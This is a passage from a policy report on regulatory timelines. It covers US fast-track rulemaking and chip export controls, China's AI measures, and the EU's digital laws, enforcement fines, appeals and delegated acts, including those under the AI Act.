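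An agency that uses one of these routes usually issues an interim final rule. If it expects no opposition, it can also issue a direct final rule, which takes effect on a set date unless someone objects. If someone does, the agency must withdraw the rule. Almost any AI rule would draw an objection, so direct final rules are a poor fit.

GAO reported in August 2026 that agencies issued 1,177 major rules between January 20, 2013 and January 20, 2025, 128 of them (11%) without a prior proposal. Of those 128, 116 were interim final rules and 12 were direct final rules. Eleven of the direct final rules were on energy and water efficiency. COVID-19 prompted 55 of the 128, and without them the share falls to about 6.5%.

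Agencies claimed good cause for 82 of the 116 interim final rules and relied on an exemption in another statute for 53, sometimes using both grounds for the same rule. Only three relied on the military and foreign affairs exception. To skip the proposal stage, an AI rule would therefore need an emergency, a subject such as exports, or a new law that tells the agency to skip it. GAO did not judge whether the agencies' reasons were valid, but a court can. Courts struck down the FTC's click-to-cancel and car dealer rules because the agency had skipped other required steps.

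An interim rule can stay binding even if the agency never issues a final version. Agencies issued no final version for 64 of the 116 interim rules during the period GAO reviewed.

The shortcuts may soon matter more for repeals. In an April 2025 memorandum, the president told agencies to repeal unlawful rules without inviting public comments wherever the good cause exception allows it. GAO considers it too early to know the effect.

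### The October 2022 chip controls

BIS released the chip rule on October 7, 2022. It required exporters to get a license to send certain advanced chips, computers containing them and chipmaking equipment to China, with a presumption of denial for most applications. The equipment controls applied the same day, the limits on Americans' help for advanced Chinese chip factories on October 12, and the chip controls on October 21. All of these controls took effect within two weeks, while carmakers had four years to install backup cameras.

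Officials told GAO for its report *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* that BIS began developing the rule in spring 2022. The rule therefore took about six months, compared with an average of just over four years for the 16 rules in GAO's earlier sample. But BIS built on public comments on emerging technologies from 2018 and information that the White House's National Security Council had supplied in January 2022.

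The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts export controls from notice and comment and from the usual 30-day wait. BIS also invoked the foreign affairs exception as a separate ground in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). For some technologies, the 2018 act has a slower procedure with a comment period. BIS declined to use it because of the "urgent need" to counter China and because it wanted to stop Chinese buyers from stockpiling chips while a proposal was pending.

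The exemptions reduced the analysis BIS had to do as well as the wait. Because the rule concerned foreign affairs, it fell outside the executive order that requires agencies to weigh costs against benefits. Because BIS did not have to publish a proposal, it also did not have to study the effects on small businesses, and it did not. It did estimate that companies would submit 1,700 more license applications a year. The White House budget office and six other departments still reviewed the draft.

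BIS softened the sudden start in two ways. Exporters could still ship goods without a license if the goods were at the dock or on their way there on October 7 and were exported before November 7. Some companies that assembled or tested chips in China for customers elsewhere could continue until April 2023.

Nvidia soon got around the limits by slowing the connection between its chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and selling the new versions, the A800 and H800, in China. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). In October 2023 BIS extended the controls to these chips by measuring total processing performance and performance density, an update that CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes as closing loopholes. Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay under the new limits. BIS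 also had to refine definitions, partly because companies complained that the rules were unclear.

A comment period might have exposed the first loophole, but it would also have given Chinese buyers months to stockpile. Nvidia could probably have designed a chip to fit under any fixed limit. Some of the later amendments therefore resulted from haste, and the rest were probably unavoidable for a product that changes every year.

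The same legal freedom lets BIS loosen controls quickly. On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the government. The law firm Pillsbury reports that BIS issued the rule 38 days later, on January 15, 2026, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips.

Enforcement was much slower than rulemaking, since skipping the proposal doesn't speed up investigations or prosecutions. On October 10, 2025, a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. Hsu and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. KEDT (2025), a Texas public broadcaster, reported that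 the local US attorney called this the first conviction in an AI diversion case. BIS may have penalized smaller breaches earlier, but the first conviction came almost three years after the chip controls began to apply.

### China's generative AI measures

China's regulators moved quickly even though they took comments. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published its draft generative AI measures on April 11, 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Comments closed on May 10, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The CAC adopted the measures at an internal meeting 13 days later, on May 23. Six other agencies also had to agree, and the seven published the final text on July 13. The measures took effect on August 15.

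The regulators could work this fast partly because no legislature had to vote and they had earlier rules to build on. China's rules on recommendation algorithms had applied since March 2022, and its rules on "deep synthesis" (deepfakes and similar content) since January 2023.

The public comments seem to have mattered despite the short time. *平衡与发展* ("Balance and Development"), by 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023) of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, credits public feedback with greatly narrowing the measures' scope. The final version applies only to services offered to the public in mainland China, which leaves out research and companies' internal use. The regulators also dropped the draft's own fines and its power to end a service, according to PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023). Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators first ask the company to correct the problem and can suspend the service if it refuses.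 Giving up these contested parts may have helped seven agencies agree within three months.

Enforcement began within a year. In mid-2024 the CAC's Chongqing branch ordered a small studio to stop offering ChatGPT, which the studio had offered without a safety assessment, according to Tech Edition's *China cracks down on unauthorised ChatGPT access on the mainland*. That binding order came a little over a year after the draft. The case was easy, since the studio had skipped a step that regulators can check without examining an AI system. By mid-2024 the CAC had also registered 117 generative AI products, and the requirement to register gives it influence over companies that it never punishes.

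China's later AI rules have been slightly slower. On December 27, 2025, the CAC released for comment a draft on AI companions, which simulate a personality and offer continuing emotional interaction (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*, 2026). The CAC and four other agencies published the final text on April 10, 2026, and the duties began on July 15, 200 days after the draft. The process was not faster even though the subject was much narrower than generative AI as a whole.

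Companies have also had longer to prepare. They had 33 days between the final text and the start of the duties for generative AI, 96 days for AI companions, and 171 days for labeling AI-generated content (March 14 to September 1, 2025). The labeling rules needed a technical standard on how to mark content, which took effect the same day as the rules (Loeb & Loeb, *China's AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1*, 2025).

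The penalties have been mild so far. In April 2026, almost eight months after the labeling duties began, the CAC announced warnings, correction orders and similar measures against three platforms, and regulators penalized the individuals responsible (Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026)). Under the companion rules, the fine for a serious violation is at most 100,000 yuan, about $15,000, or twice that if someone is harmed, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). A large platform can easily afford these fines, so an order to stop the service is the more serious threat.

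### The rules of 2010 to 2012

By the end of 2012, US agencies had finished 61 major rules, 35 under the 2010 health insurance law and 26 under the financial reform law, but these are weaker evidence of speed. Some were very quick. For example, agencies issued an interim final rule on preventive care in July 2010, four months after the health law passed, and listed it in the Unified Agenda only that fall.

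The Cato Institute article that counted the rules attributes the burst to White House priority and the approaching election, but it doesn't give the duration of each rule. Its median for large rules was about 13 months, so it is not surprising that agencies finished many of them within two and a half years of a new law. The burst mainly shows that agencies can finish many rules at once.

The count also leaves out unfinished rules, such as the more than 40% of the financial law's required rules that agencies still hadn't written by May 2023. A forecaster in 2010 who used the rules that were finished quickly as a reference class would have badly underestimated how long the rest would take.

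The article also argues that haste leads to poor analysis. GAO's newer figures only partly support this. Agencies estimated the economic effects of 18 of the 55 pandemic rules (33%), compared with 93% of the interim final rules from before and after the emergency. However, 30 of the pandemic rules belonged to a single small-business loan program and had no estimates. Agencies estimated the effects of 72% of the other 25.

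### What the fast cases share

| Case | Legal basis | Who had to agree | Scope | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip controls | Export law of 2018 | Commerce, after review by the White House and six departments | Advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, mainly for China | About 6 months from start of work to first duties |
| China's generative AI measures | Existing laws | Seven agencies | Services offered to the public | 126 days from draft to duties |
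| China's AI companion rules | Existing laws | Five agencies | Services offering emotional interaction | 200 days from draft to duties |
| US health and finance rules | Two laws from 2010 | The issuing agency, usually with White House review | Varied | Under 3 years from law to final rule |

In every case the agency already had legal authority, the government wanted the rule soon, and few bodies could block it. Looking only at fast rules is weak evidence that these features made them fast, because slow rules may have the same features. The backup-camera rule had a clear statute and a narrow subject, and it still stalled in White House review.

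The reporting rule for large AI models is a closer comparison. BIS also wrote that rule under an existing law and on a narrow subject, but it published a proposal first and had not finished the rule when the president's term ended. The legal route probably explains much of the difference in speed, although the White House may also have considered the chip controls more urgent.

A forecaster should first check whether a US agency can lawfully issue the rule without proposing it. If a proposal is required, the ordinary base rates still apply, though strong political support may make the rule faster than average. If the agency can skip the proposal, there is no period between proposal and final rule to forecast, and the agency may reveal very little before the rule is binding. The main public hint of the chip rule was a speech by the National Security Advisor in September 2022, one month before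 the rule.

Forecasting how often such rules appear makes more sense than forecasting how long they take. BIS changed its chip controls every year from 2022 to 2026, sometimes more than once. It never enforced one of those changes, the export rule of January 2025. A company that sells advanced chips should therefore expect at least one change in any 12 months, though this record is little help in predicting whether the next change will be stricter or looser.

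In China, two rules took 126 and 200 days to go from published draft to binding duties, which suggests a range of four to seven months. That range is too narrow to rely on because it comes from only two cases and leaves out any drafts that regulators shelved.

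## EU data protection and platform laws, from proposal to first fine

Three important EU digital laws took between four and seven years to go from formal proposal to first large fine. They are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits how organizations use personal data; the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which limits the largest platforms' ability to shut out competitors; and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers illegal content and deceptive design online. EU laws take years because the European Parliament and the Council have to agree on the same text, whereas China's regulators turned a draft on generative AI into binding duties in 126 days.

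### The path of an EU law

After the European Commission proposes a law, Parliament and the Council each work out a position. According to the European Parliament, the two must agree on a law before it can be adopted, and they have up to three rounds, or "readings", to do so. The first reading has no time limit, so a proposal can stay there for years.

Most of the bargaining happens in "trilogues", closed meetings between negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission. According to European Sources Online, the Commission proposed the DMA on December 15, 2020. The Council settled its position 11 months after the proposal and Parliament after 12, and the negotiators then needed only three months to reach a deal, on March 24, 2022. Parliament and the Council voted on the final text in July and signed it on September 14, almost six months after the deal.

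An EU law usually enters into force 20 days after publication in the *Official Journal*, but its duties often begin much later. A regulation, such as the GDPR, applies directly to companies, while a directive requires member states to pass their own laws, which typically adds about two years.

### How long adoption takes

The European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure* covers the 415 laws that Parliament and the Council signed between July 2019 and July 2024. They took an average of 20 months from proposal to signature. That figure includes emergency laws on the pandemic, Brexit and Ukraine, which took 1.7 months on average. Without them the average is 24 months, which is the better starting point for forecasting an AI law.

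Parliament and the Council agreed on 86% of the 2019–2024 laws at first reading, after an average of 17 months, or 20 excluding emergency laws. The rest needed a second reading and took 39 months on average. The previous five-year term was similar, with averages of 18 and 39 months according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024). But almost all the second-reading laws of 2019–2024 were spending programs that the Commission proposed in 2018, and the 2019 election interrupted them, which partly explains why they took so long.

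Elections delay EU laws but seldom end them. The Parliament elected in 2019 inherited 130 unfinished proposals. It continued work on 117, restarted three and asked the Commission to withdraw ten. A new US president from the other party is much more likely to drop unfinished rules. The next European election is due in 2029. At the average pace, a law that the Commission proposes in early 2027 would pass just before then, and a slower one would have to wait for the new Parliament.

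These averages count only finished laws, and about 120 proposals were still pending in mid-2024. One was a 2016 proposal on social security for people who work across borders. Negotiators had reached two provisional deals on it, and the member states had rejected both. A directive on women on company boards passed in that term, after the Council had blocked it for ten years.

### Three laws at five milestones

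The table gives the date of each milestone, with the months since the previous one in parentheses. Adoption is the date of signature. The DMA and DSA columns use the dates for the largest platforms, which received the first fines.

| Milestone | GDPR | DMA | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proposal | January 2012 | December 2020 | December 2020 |
| Adoption | April 2016 (51) | September 2022 (21) | October 2022 (22) |
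| Application date | May 2018 (25) | March 2024 (18) | August 2023 (10) |
| Penalties possible | May 2018 (0) | March 2024 (0) | August 2023 (0) |
| First large fine | January 2019 (8) | April 2025 (14) | December 2025 (27) |
| Total months | 84 | 52 | 60 |

The stages do not always add up exactly to the total because of rounding.

The GDPR took more than twice as long to adopt as the other two laws. Parliament settled its position in March 2014, shortly before an election, but the Council did not settle its own until June 2015, more than three years after the proposal.

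When the DMA entered into force, the European Commission's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) said that lawmakers had agreed on it in "record-time". The DMA took 21 months, almost exactly the average for first-reading laws outside emergencies, but that average includes many uncontested technical laws. Pierce made the same objection to the Interior Department's figures. For a contested EU law, 21 months is therefore faster than typical.

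A law's formal application date can differ from the date companies must comply. According to the European Commission, the DMA formally became applicable on May 2, 2023. But the Commission first had to designate the "gatekeepers", the companies with duties under the law, and those companies then had six months to comply. A forecaster who used the formal date would have been ten months early. The DSA applied to the largest platforms from late August 2023, four months after the Commission designated them, and to most others from February 2024.

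Lawmakers controlled most of the time from proposal to first fine, because they negotiated the laws and decided how long companies had to prepare. These two stages took 76 of the GDPR's 84 months, 39 of the DMA's 52 and 32 of the DSA's 60. The preparation time is the easiest part to forecast because it is written into the law. All three laws began to apply on schedule, although lawmakers later postponed parts of the AI Act.

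### Who enforces the law

Enforcers took 8 months to issue the first large GDPR fine and 27 months to issue the first DSA fine. The GDPR figure is misleadingly low because regulators took much longer to fine the companies that handle the most personal data. Some regulators issued smaller fines even sooner, including Portugal's, which fined a hospital €400,000 in 2018.

National regulators enforce the GDPR. If a company operates in several countries, the regulator in the country of its main EU office leads the case. For many American technology companies, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). France's regulator could fine Google €50 million in January 2019 only because it found that Google's Irish office did not yet decide how the company used the data in question. Two campaign groups had also filed the complaints behind the case within days of the GDPR's application date.

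Ireland was slower than France. A table in the Fiscal Council's *Potential windfalls from data protection fines* (2024) lists every Irish fine above €5 million up to June 2024. The earliest is a €225 million fine on WhatsApp in August 2021, 39 months after the GDPR began to apply. A forecaster in 2018 would have needed very different estimates for France and Ireland of when a large American platform would first receive a heavy fine.

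Procedure explains part of the delay. The lead regulator must send its draft decision to the other regulators concerned, and if they object and the regulators cannot agree, a board of all the national regulators settles the dispute. In the WhatsApp case, Ireland opened its inquiry in December 2018, sent out the draft in December 2020 and issued the final decision eight months later, after the board told it to raise the fine. To speed this up, the EU adopted a regulation in November 2025 that will generally give regulators 15 months for cross-border investigations, with up to 12 more for complex ones.

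The Commission alone enforces the DMA, so it doesn't have to settle disputes between national regulators. It is supposed to try to finish each case within 12 months. It opened investigations of Apple, Meta and Google in March 2024. On April 23, 2025, 13 months later, it fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million (Munch, 2025, *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA*). It fined Google €890 million in July 2026, after 28 months, more than a year past the target (Xinhua, 2026, *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions*).

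The DSA sets no such target. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X on December 18, 2023 and fined it €120 million on December 5, 2025, partly over the misleading blue checkmarks on paid accounts (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment* (2025), published by the DSA Observatory nine days before the fine, cited the law's complexity as a reason for the lack of sanctions and also considered the role of geopolitics. The US government has objected loudly to EU penalties on American companies, but nobody can measure how many months those objections added.

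| Case | Authority | Investigation opened | Fine | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple and Meta, DMA | Commission | March 2024 | April 2025 | 13 each |
| Instagram, GDPR | Ireland | September 2020 | September 2022 | 24 |
| X, DSA | Commission | December 2023 | December 2025 | 24 |
| Google, DMA | Commission | March 2024 | July 2026 | 28 |
| WhatsApp, GDPR | Ireland | December 2018 | August 2021 | 32 |
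| Google location data, GDPR | Ireland | February 2020 | September 2026 | 79 |

The median length of these seven investigations is 24 months, so two years is a reasonable first guess for a large case. That is probably a little low, because the list leaves out investigations that are still open. The count also starts when the authority opens a case, which may be long after people first complained. The complaints behind the Google location fine go back to 2018, according to The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026).

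The Commission shares enforcement of the DSA with national authorities, which supervise the smaller platforms. In May 2025, the Commission decided to take five member states to court because they had not appointed an authority or had not given it the necessary powers. The DSA's duties and penalties had applied since February 2024, but those countries had no authority able to impose the penalties. A forecaster should check whether an enforcer with the necessary powers exists before counting from the application date.

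### Appeals and unpaid fines

A company may not pay a fine for years after receiving it. By September 2026 Ireland's DPC had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and collected barely €20 million, less than half of one percent (The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026)). The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026) lists the amounts by year, using figures released in January.

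| Year of fine | Imposed | Paid by January 2026 | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | €785,000 | €75,000 | 10% |
| 2021 | €225 million | €800,000 | 0.4% |
| 2022 | Just over €1 billion | €17 million | 1.7% |
| 2023 | €1.55 billion | €815,000 | 0.05% |
| 2024 | €652 million | €582,500 | 0.09% |
| 2025 | Over €530 million | €125,000 | 0.02% |

Irish law is the main reason for the delay in collecting fines. The Data Protection Commission (DPC)'s *Decisions* page explains that a fine becomes payable only when a court confirms it, and that the regulator can't collect anything while an appeal is pending. Of the nine fines above €5 million that Ireland had imposed by June 2024, eight were under appeal. The exception was a €17 million fine on Meta, which accounts for most of the money collected so far. The DPC said in January 2026 that many of the others depended on a WhatsApp case at the EU's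 highest court. Google challenged its €403 million location-data fine in court within about two months (The Irish Times' *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data* (2026)).

These figures are not a reliable guide to the whole EU, since other countries have different procedures. France's highest administrative court upheld the €50 million Google fine in June 2020, 17 months after the regulator imposed it.

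Companies can challenge the Commission's decisions at the EU's General Court, then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. X has asked the General Court to annul its fine, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's case (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). The General Court ruled on Apple's September 2023 designation as a gatekeeper in July 2026, 34 months later (Xinhua, *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act*, 2026). It agreed to fast-track the case of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, which took only ten months. If X's case takes as long as Apple's, the ruling would come around October 2028.

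A second appeal can double the time between a fine and the final ruling on it. In 2018, the Commission fined Google €4.34 billion under the EU's general competition rules for restrictions it placed on makers of Android phones. The General Court cut the fine by 5% in 2022, and the Court of Justice dismissed Google's appeal on July 2, 2026, eight years after the Commission's decision.

Companies may still have to change their behavior during an appeal, because a challenge does not automatically suspend a Commission decision. The Commission gave Google 60 days to end the practices behind its July 2026 DMA fine or face further daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. Forecasts of when a law will start to cost a company money should therefore use the date of the decision, adding three to eight years only to estimate when the company will pay a contested fine.

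### Two proposals that never became law

The GDPR, the DMA and the DSA all passed, so their average time can't be used to estimate the chance that a proposal fails. Two other digital proposals from the same period failed.

The Commission proposed the ePrivacy Regulation in January 2017 to update the rules on cookies and the confidentiality of messages. It wanted the regulation to apply from May 25, 2018, the same day as the GDPR. That left 16 months for adoption and preparation, although adoption alone takes 24 months on average. The member states needed four years to agree on the Council's position, and the negotiations with Parliament then stalled.

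The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, would have made it easier for people harmed by an AI system to sue. It would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a company's fault had caused the harm. In February 2025, when the ePrivacy Regulation had been pending for eight years and the AI Liability Directive for a little over two, the Commission announced that it would withdraw both because it saw no prospect of agreement. It withdrew them later that year.

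The three proposals that became law took an average of 31 months to adopt, with a median of 22. Of all five proposals, including the two that failed, 40% had become law after 22 months and 60% after 51 months.

That 60% success rate is too pessimistic because the five cases are well known and not a random sample. Four other digital proposals from these years became law: the Data Governance Act, the Data Act, the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act. Including them, two of nine proposals (22%) failed, and half had become law after about 25 months. The failure rate across all subjects is lower still. The Commission withdrew 43 proposals between 2019 and 2024 while lawmakers adopted 415, so about 9% of these were withdrawn. For a new digital law, a fair starting estimate is a 10–20% chance of failure.

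A proposal's age only weakly predicts whether it will fail. Four years after they were proposed, the GDPR was three months from adoption and the ePrivacy Regulation was about to get its first agreed Council position. In 2016, the deal that Parliament and the Council had already made on the GDPR was a more useful sign that it would pass. Even a deal is not always final, as the social security proposal shows.

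## EU delegated and implementing acts: hormone disruptors and connected devices

EU lawmakers often leave the technical details of a law to the European Commission, which adds them later in delegated and implementing acts. The formal steps can take as little as two to four months, but the Commission often needs years. It adopted one well-known act almost four years after the legal deadline. Until the Commission adopts these acts, companies may not know exactly what the law requires.

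### How the Commission makes them

A delegated act supplements or amends non-essential parts of a law, while an implementing act sets uniform conditions for applying it. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can use a delegated act to add to the list of high-risk uses. It used an implementing act to set out how it will evaluate AI models and fine their developers.

For a delegated act, the Commission first consults experts from the member states. It then usually publishes the draft for four weeks of public feedback, makes any changes, and adopts it. Parliament and the Council then have a set period, often two months, in which either can veto the act but not amend it. If neither objects, the act appears in the *Official Journal*. The AI Act sets an objection period of three months, which Parliament or the Council can extend by another three. Either can also take back the Commission's power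 to make such acts, according to *Chapter XI* in the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's online copy of the Act.

For an implementing act, a committee of member state officials votes on the draft before the Commission adopts it. Parliament and the Council have no veto, so the Commission can publish the act immediately. The Commission adopted the AI Act's rules on evaluations and fines, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), on July 20, 2026, and published them the next day.

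In theory, a delegated act needs about three months, or four under the AI Act, for public feedback and the objection period. An implementing act needs about six weeks, because the committee normally gets the draft at least two weeks before it meets.

The actual times are longer. The table compares two delegated acts on internet-connected devices, using dates from the Commission's memoranda to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 29.10.2021* (2021) and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 20.7.2023* (2023). The 2021 act created new cybersecurity duties, while the 2023 act only postponed them by a year and corrected an error.

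| Step | Act creating the duties | Act postponing them |
|---|---|---|
| First meeting with the expert group | September 18, 2020 | April 30, 2023 |
| Public feedback on the draft | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Adoption | October 29, 2021 | July 20, 2023 |
| Publication | January 12, 2022 | October 27, 2023 |
| Total time | 16 months | 6 months |

Six months is probably close to the practical minimum for a delegated act, because the postponement changed almost nothing and the member states' experts endorsed it unanimously.

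Nearly all the uncertainty in forecasting these acts is in the time before adoption. These two acts, a third that will repeal the device duties, and the biocide criteria discussed below were each published 72 to 99 days after adoption. Forecasts for acts under the AI Act should add a month for the longer objection period.

### Delays in ecodesign and financial rules

The best measurements of that earlier stage come from ecodesign, the EU policy that sets minimum energy efficiency and other requirements for products. The Commission sets the requirements for each type of product in an implementing act and designs the product's energy label in a delegated act. The Commission estimates that the process takes about three and a half years from the start of the first study to publication.

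The European Court of Auditors' *EU action on Ecodesign and Energy Labelling* (2020) checked that estimate against three product groups. The rules took six years for refrigerators, seven for heaters, and eight for televisions and monitors. The median overrun was 100%, compared with 20% for Britain's rail projects. The auditors chose these products for their energy use, so rules for other products may have moved faster.

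Some of the delay was political. In 2015 the Commission froze its ecodesign work for almost two years after a court case over vacuum cleaners and bad press about overregulation. Most of the rest came from the Commission's own procedures. Its first studies of refrigerators and televisions lacked information it needed, and commissioning new ones added four years. It held three public consultations on televisions and updated its study of their economic effects twice. From 2016 it also adopted the rules for several products as a single package, so rules that were ready had to wait for the others.

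Late rules can also be out of date by the time they take effect. A 2013 act required the most common heaters to reach 86% efficiency from 2015, but the average heater sold in 2013 already did. An AI rule with a fixed numerical threshold could become outdated faster, because AI changes much faster than heaters do.

The delays continued after the audit. By September 2021 the Commission had completed only 25% of the ecodesign and labeling work it had planned for 2016 to 2019, according to an article for the European Environmental Bureau, a federation of campaign groups (Goffredo, 2021). Goffredo mainly blames a lack of staff.

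There seems to be no count of late delegated and implementing acts in financial regulation, but the Commission has said how many it chose to put off. Financial laws passed between 2019 and 2024 gave it about 430 powers to adopt such acts. In October 2025 it told the EU's financial supervisors that it considered 115 of them "non-essential", according to A&L Goodbody's *European Commission de-prioritises the adoption of 115 Level 2 acts* (2025). It will not adopt those before October 1, 2027, and it plans to ask lawmakers to change or delete any earlier legal deadlines, as it explains in *De-prioritisation of Level 2 acts in financial services legislation* (2025).

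That is 27% of the total. A forecaster who had corrected each due date for the usual delay would still have missed the postponement, because the Commission decided to postpone the acts all at once.

### The hormone disruptor criteria

Hormone disruptors, formally endocrine disruptors, are chemicals that harm health by interfering with the body's hormones. In May 2012 the EU adopted a law on biocides, products such as insecticides and disinfectants that control harmful organisms. The law bars most hormone disruptors from these products, and it required the Commission to set the criteria for identifying these chemicals in a delegated act by December 13, 2013.

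The Commission had proposed criteria for identifying hormone disruptors by the summer of 2013, but critics objected that the criteria had no scientific basis and would disrupt the EU market. The Commission then argued that it first had to study the effects of the possible solutions, and it missed the deadline.

Sweden sued in July 2014, and the Council supported it. On December 16, 2015, the EU's General Court ruled in *Judgment in Case T-521/14 Sweden v Commission* (2015) that the Commission had broken the law by missing the deadline. The criticism did not excuse the Commission, because the law gave it a clear and unconditional duty with a date. The law did not require a study of effects, and a study would not have justified the delay. The court also noted that the Commission had never proposed moving the date.

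The ruling did not speed up the Commission much. In a suit of this kind, an EU court can only declare that an institution unlawfully failed to act, and cannot set a new deadline as a US court can.

The Commission presented two drafts of criteria for identifying endocrine disruptors in June 2016, one for biocides and one for pesticides, according to CosmeticOBS's *The European Commission has published the criteria to identify endocrine disruptors*. It adopted the biocide criteria on September 4, 2017 as *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/2100*, and they applied from June 7, 2018. EU agencies published scientific guidance on using them the same day, according to the Dutch regulator Ctgb's *Endocrine disruption*.

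Food Packaging Forum's *EDC criteria and guidance document* (2017) reports that Parliament vetoed the pesticide criteria in October 2017. The Commission adopted a revised text in April 2018, which applied from November 10, 2018 (Commission dates, reproduced by Chemycal). The veto put the pesticide criteria about five months behind the biocide ones. This delay was short compared with the years the Commission had already lost, but a forecaster who assumed a fixed objection period would have missed it.

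| Step | Date | Months after the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Legal deadline for the biocide criteria | December 13, 2013 | 0 |
| Sweden sues | July 4, 2014 | 7 |
| Court rules against the Commission | December 16, 2015 | 24 |
| Commission presents new drafts | June 2016 | 30 |
| Commission adopts the biocide criteria | September 4, 2017 | 45 |
| Biocide criteria apply | June 7, 2018 | 54 |

Lawmakers gave the Commission 19 months to produce the criteria, and it took 63. That 44-month delay was extreme compared with US agency rules that missed a deadline, which came out about 13 months late on average. The case is famous partly because the delay was so long, and the court noted that suits over a failure to act are comparatively rare.

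### The cybersecurity duties for connected devices

In December 2016 Norway's consumer council reported that some internet-connected toys did little to protect children's privacy and security. The Commission could already act under the EU's 2014 law on radio equipment, which covers any device that communicates by radio. The law lists cybersecurity requirements that take effect only when the Commission applies them to particular kinds of device.

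Several manufacturers wanted a general cybersecurity law instead. The Commission set that idea aside partly because negotiating a new law with Parliament and the Council would probably take longer than a delegated act. It adopted the act in October 2021. The duties covered phones, smart cameras, connected toys, fitness trackers and similar devices, and were due to start on August 1, 2024, 30 months after the act entered into force.

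The act stated the requirements only in general terms, for example that a device must protect personal data. The details were to come from harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If the Commission cites a standard in the *Official Journal*, the law presumes that a product that follows it meets the matching requirement. Without this "presumption of conformity", companies find it much harder to show that they comply.

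In August 2022, six months after the act entered into force, the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards by September 30, 2023. Nobody had written European standards on these subjects for such devices before, and the bodies asked for at least nine more months. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2444* (2023) postponed the duties by a year, to August 1, 2025. Some companies asked for a longer delay, while some respondents opposed any delay because of the security risks.

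The Commission cited the standards on January 30, 2025, in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138* (2025), almost 30 months after requesting them and six months after the original start date. Companies had six months left to use them before the new start date.

The citation also came with restrictions. A company that follows the standards gets no presumption of conformity if users can choose not to set a password. The standards' tests of secure updates on devices that handle money also give no presumption of conformity, because the Commission considered those tests too weak. A forecast of when a standard will be ready should therefore allow for the chance that companies can rely on only part of it.

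The EU later passed a general law, the Cyber Resilience Act, in October 2024. It applies in full from December 11, 2027, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/339* (2026) repeals the device duties that day. Even with the postponement, the delegated act brought in those duties 28 months before that date.

The duties began to apply almost five years after the first expert meeting. Making the act took 16 months. Companies and standards bodies had the other 43 months, including the extra year, to prepare.

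### The AI Act's own acts

The AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. Kai Zenner, an aide to a member of the European Parliament, counted 39 pieces of secondary legislation in the Act, in a list on the Future of Life Institute's website. Eight are delegated acts, nine are implementing acts, and most of the others are guidelines, templates and codes. Table.Media's *AI Act overview of deadlines and responsibilities* (2024) cites Zenner as reporting that the Commission told committees it would have to prepare around 70 delegated and implementing acts. The larger number may include several uses of the same power.

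Eight articles of the original Act allow the Commission to adopt delegated acts. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, added two more (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

| Subject of the delegated acts | Article | Due date |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions from the high-risk category | 6 | None |
| List of high-risk uses | 7 | None |
| Technical documentation for high-risk systems | 11 | None |
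| Procedures for checking that high-risk systems comply | 43 | None |
| Contents of the declaration of conformity | 47 | None |
| Thresholds for general-purpose models with systemic risk | 51 | None |
| Criteria for designating such models | 52 | None |
| Documentation and measurement methods for general-purpose models | 53 | None |
| Lighter duties for AI in products under other safety laws (added 2026) | 2 | August 2, 2027 |
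| Categories of AI system that testing bodies may assess (added 2026) | 30 | None |

A Portuguese government page, *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, lists six subjects on which the Commission must adopt implementing acts.

| Required implementing act | Article | Due date | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel of independent experts | 68 | None | Adopted in March 2025 |
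| Evaluations of general-purpose models | 92 | None | Adopted July 20, 2026 |
| Procedures for fining developers of those models | 101 | None | Adopted July 20, 2026, in the same act |
| Regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI under supervision | 58 | None | A Commission priority for 2026 |
| Plans for testing high-risk AI in real conditions | 60 | None | No sign of adoption |
| Template for monitoring high-risk AI after sale | 72 | February 2, 2026 | No sign of adoption |

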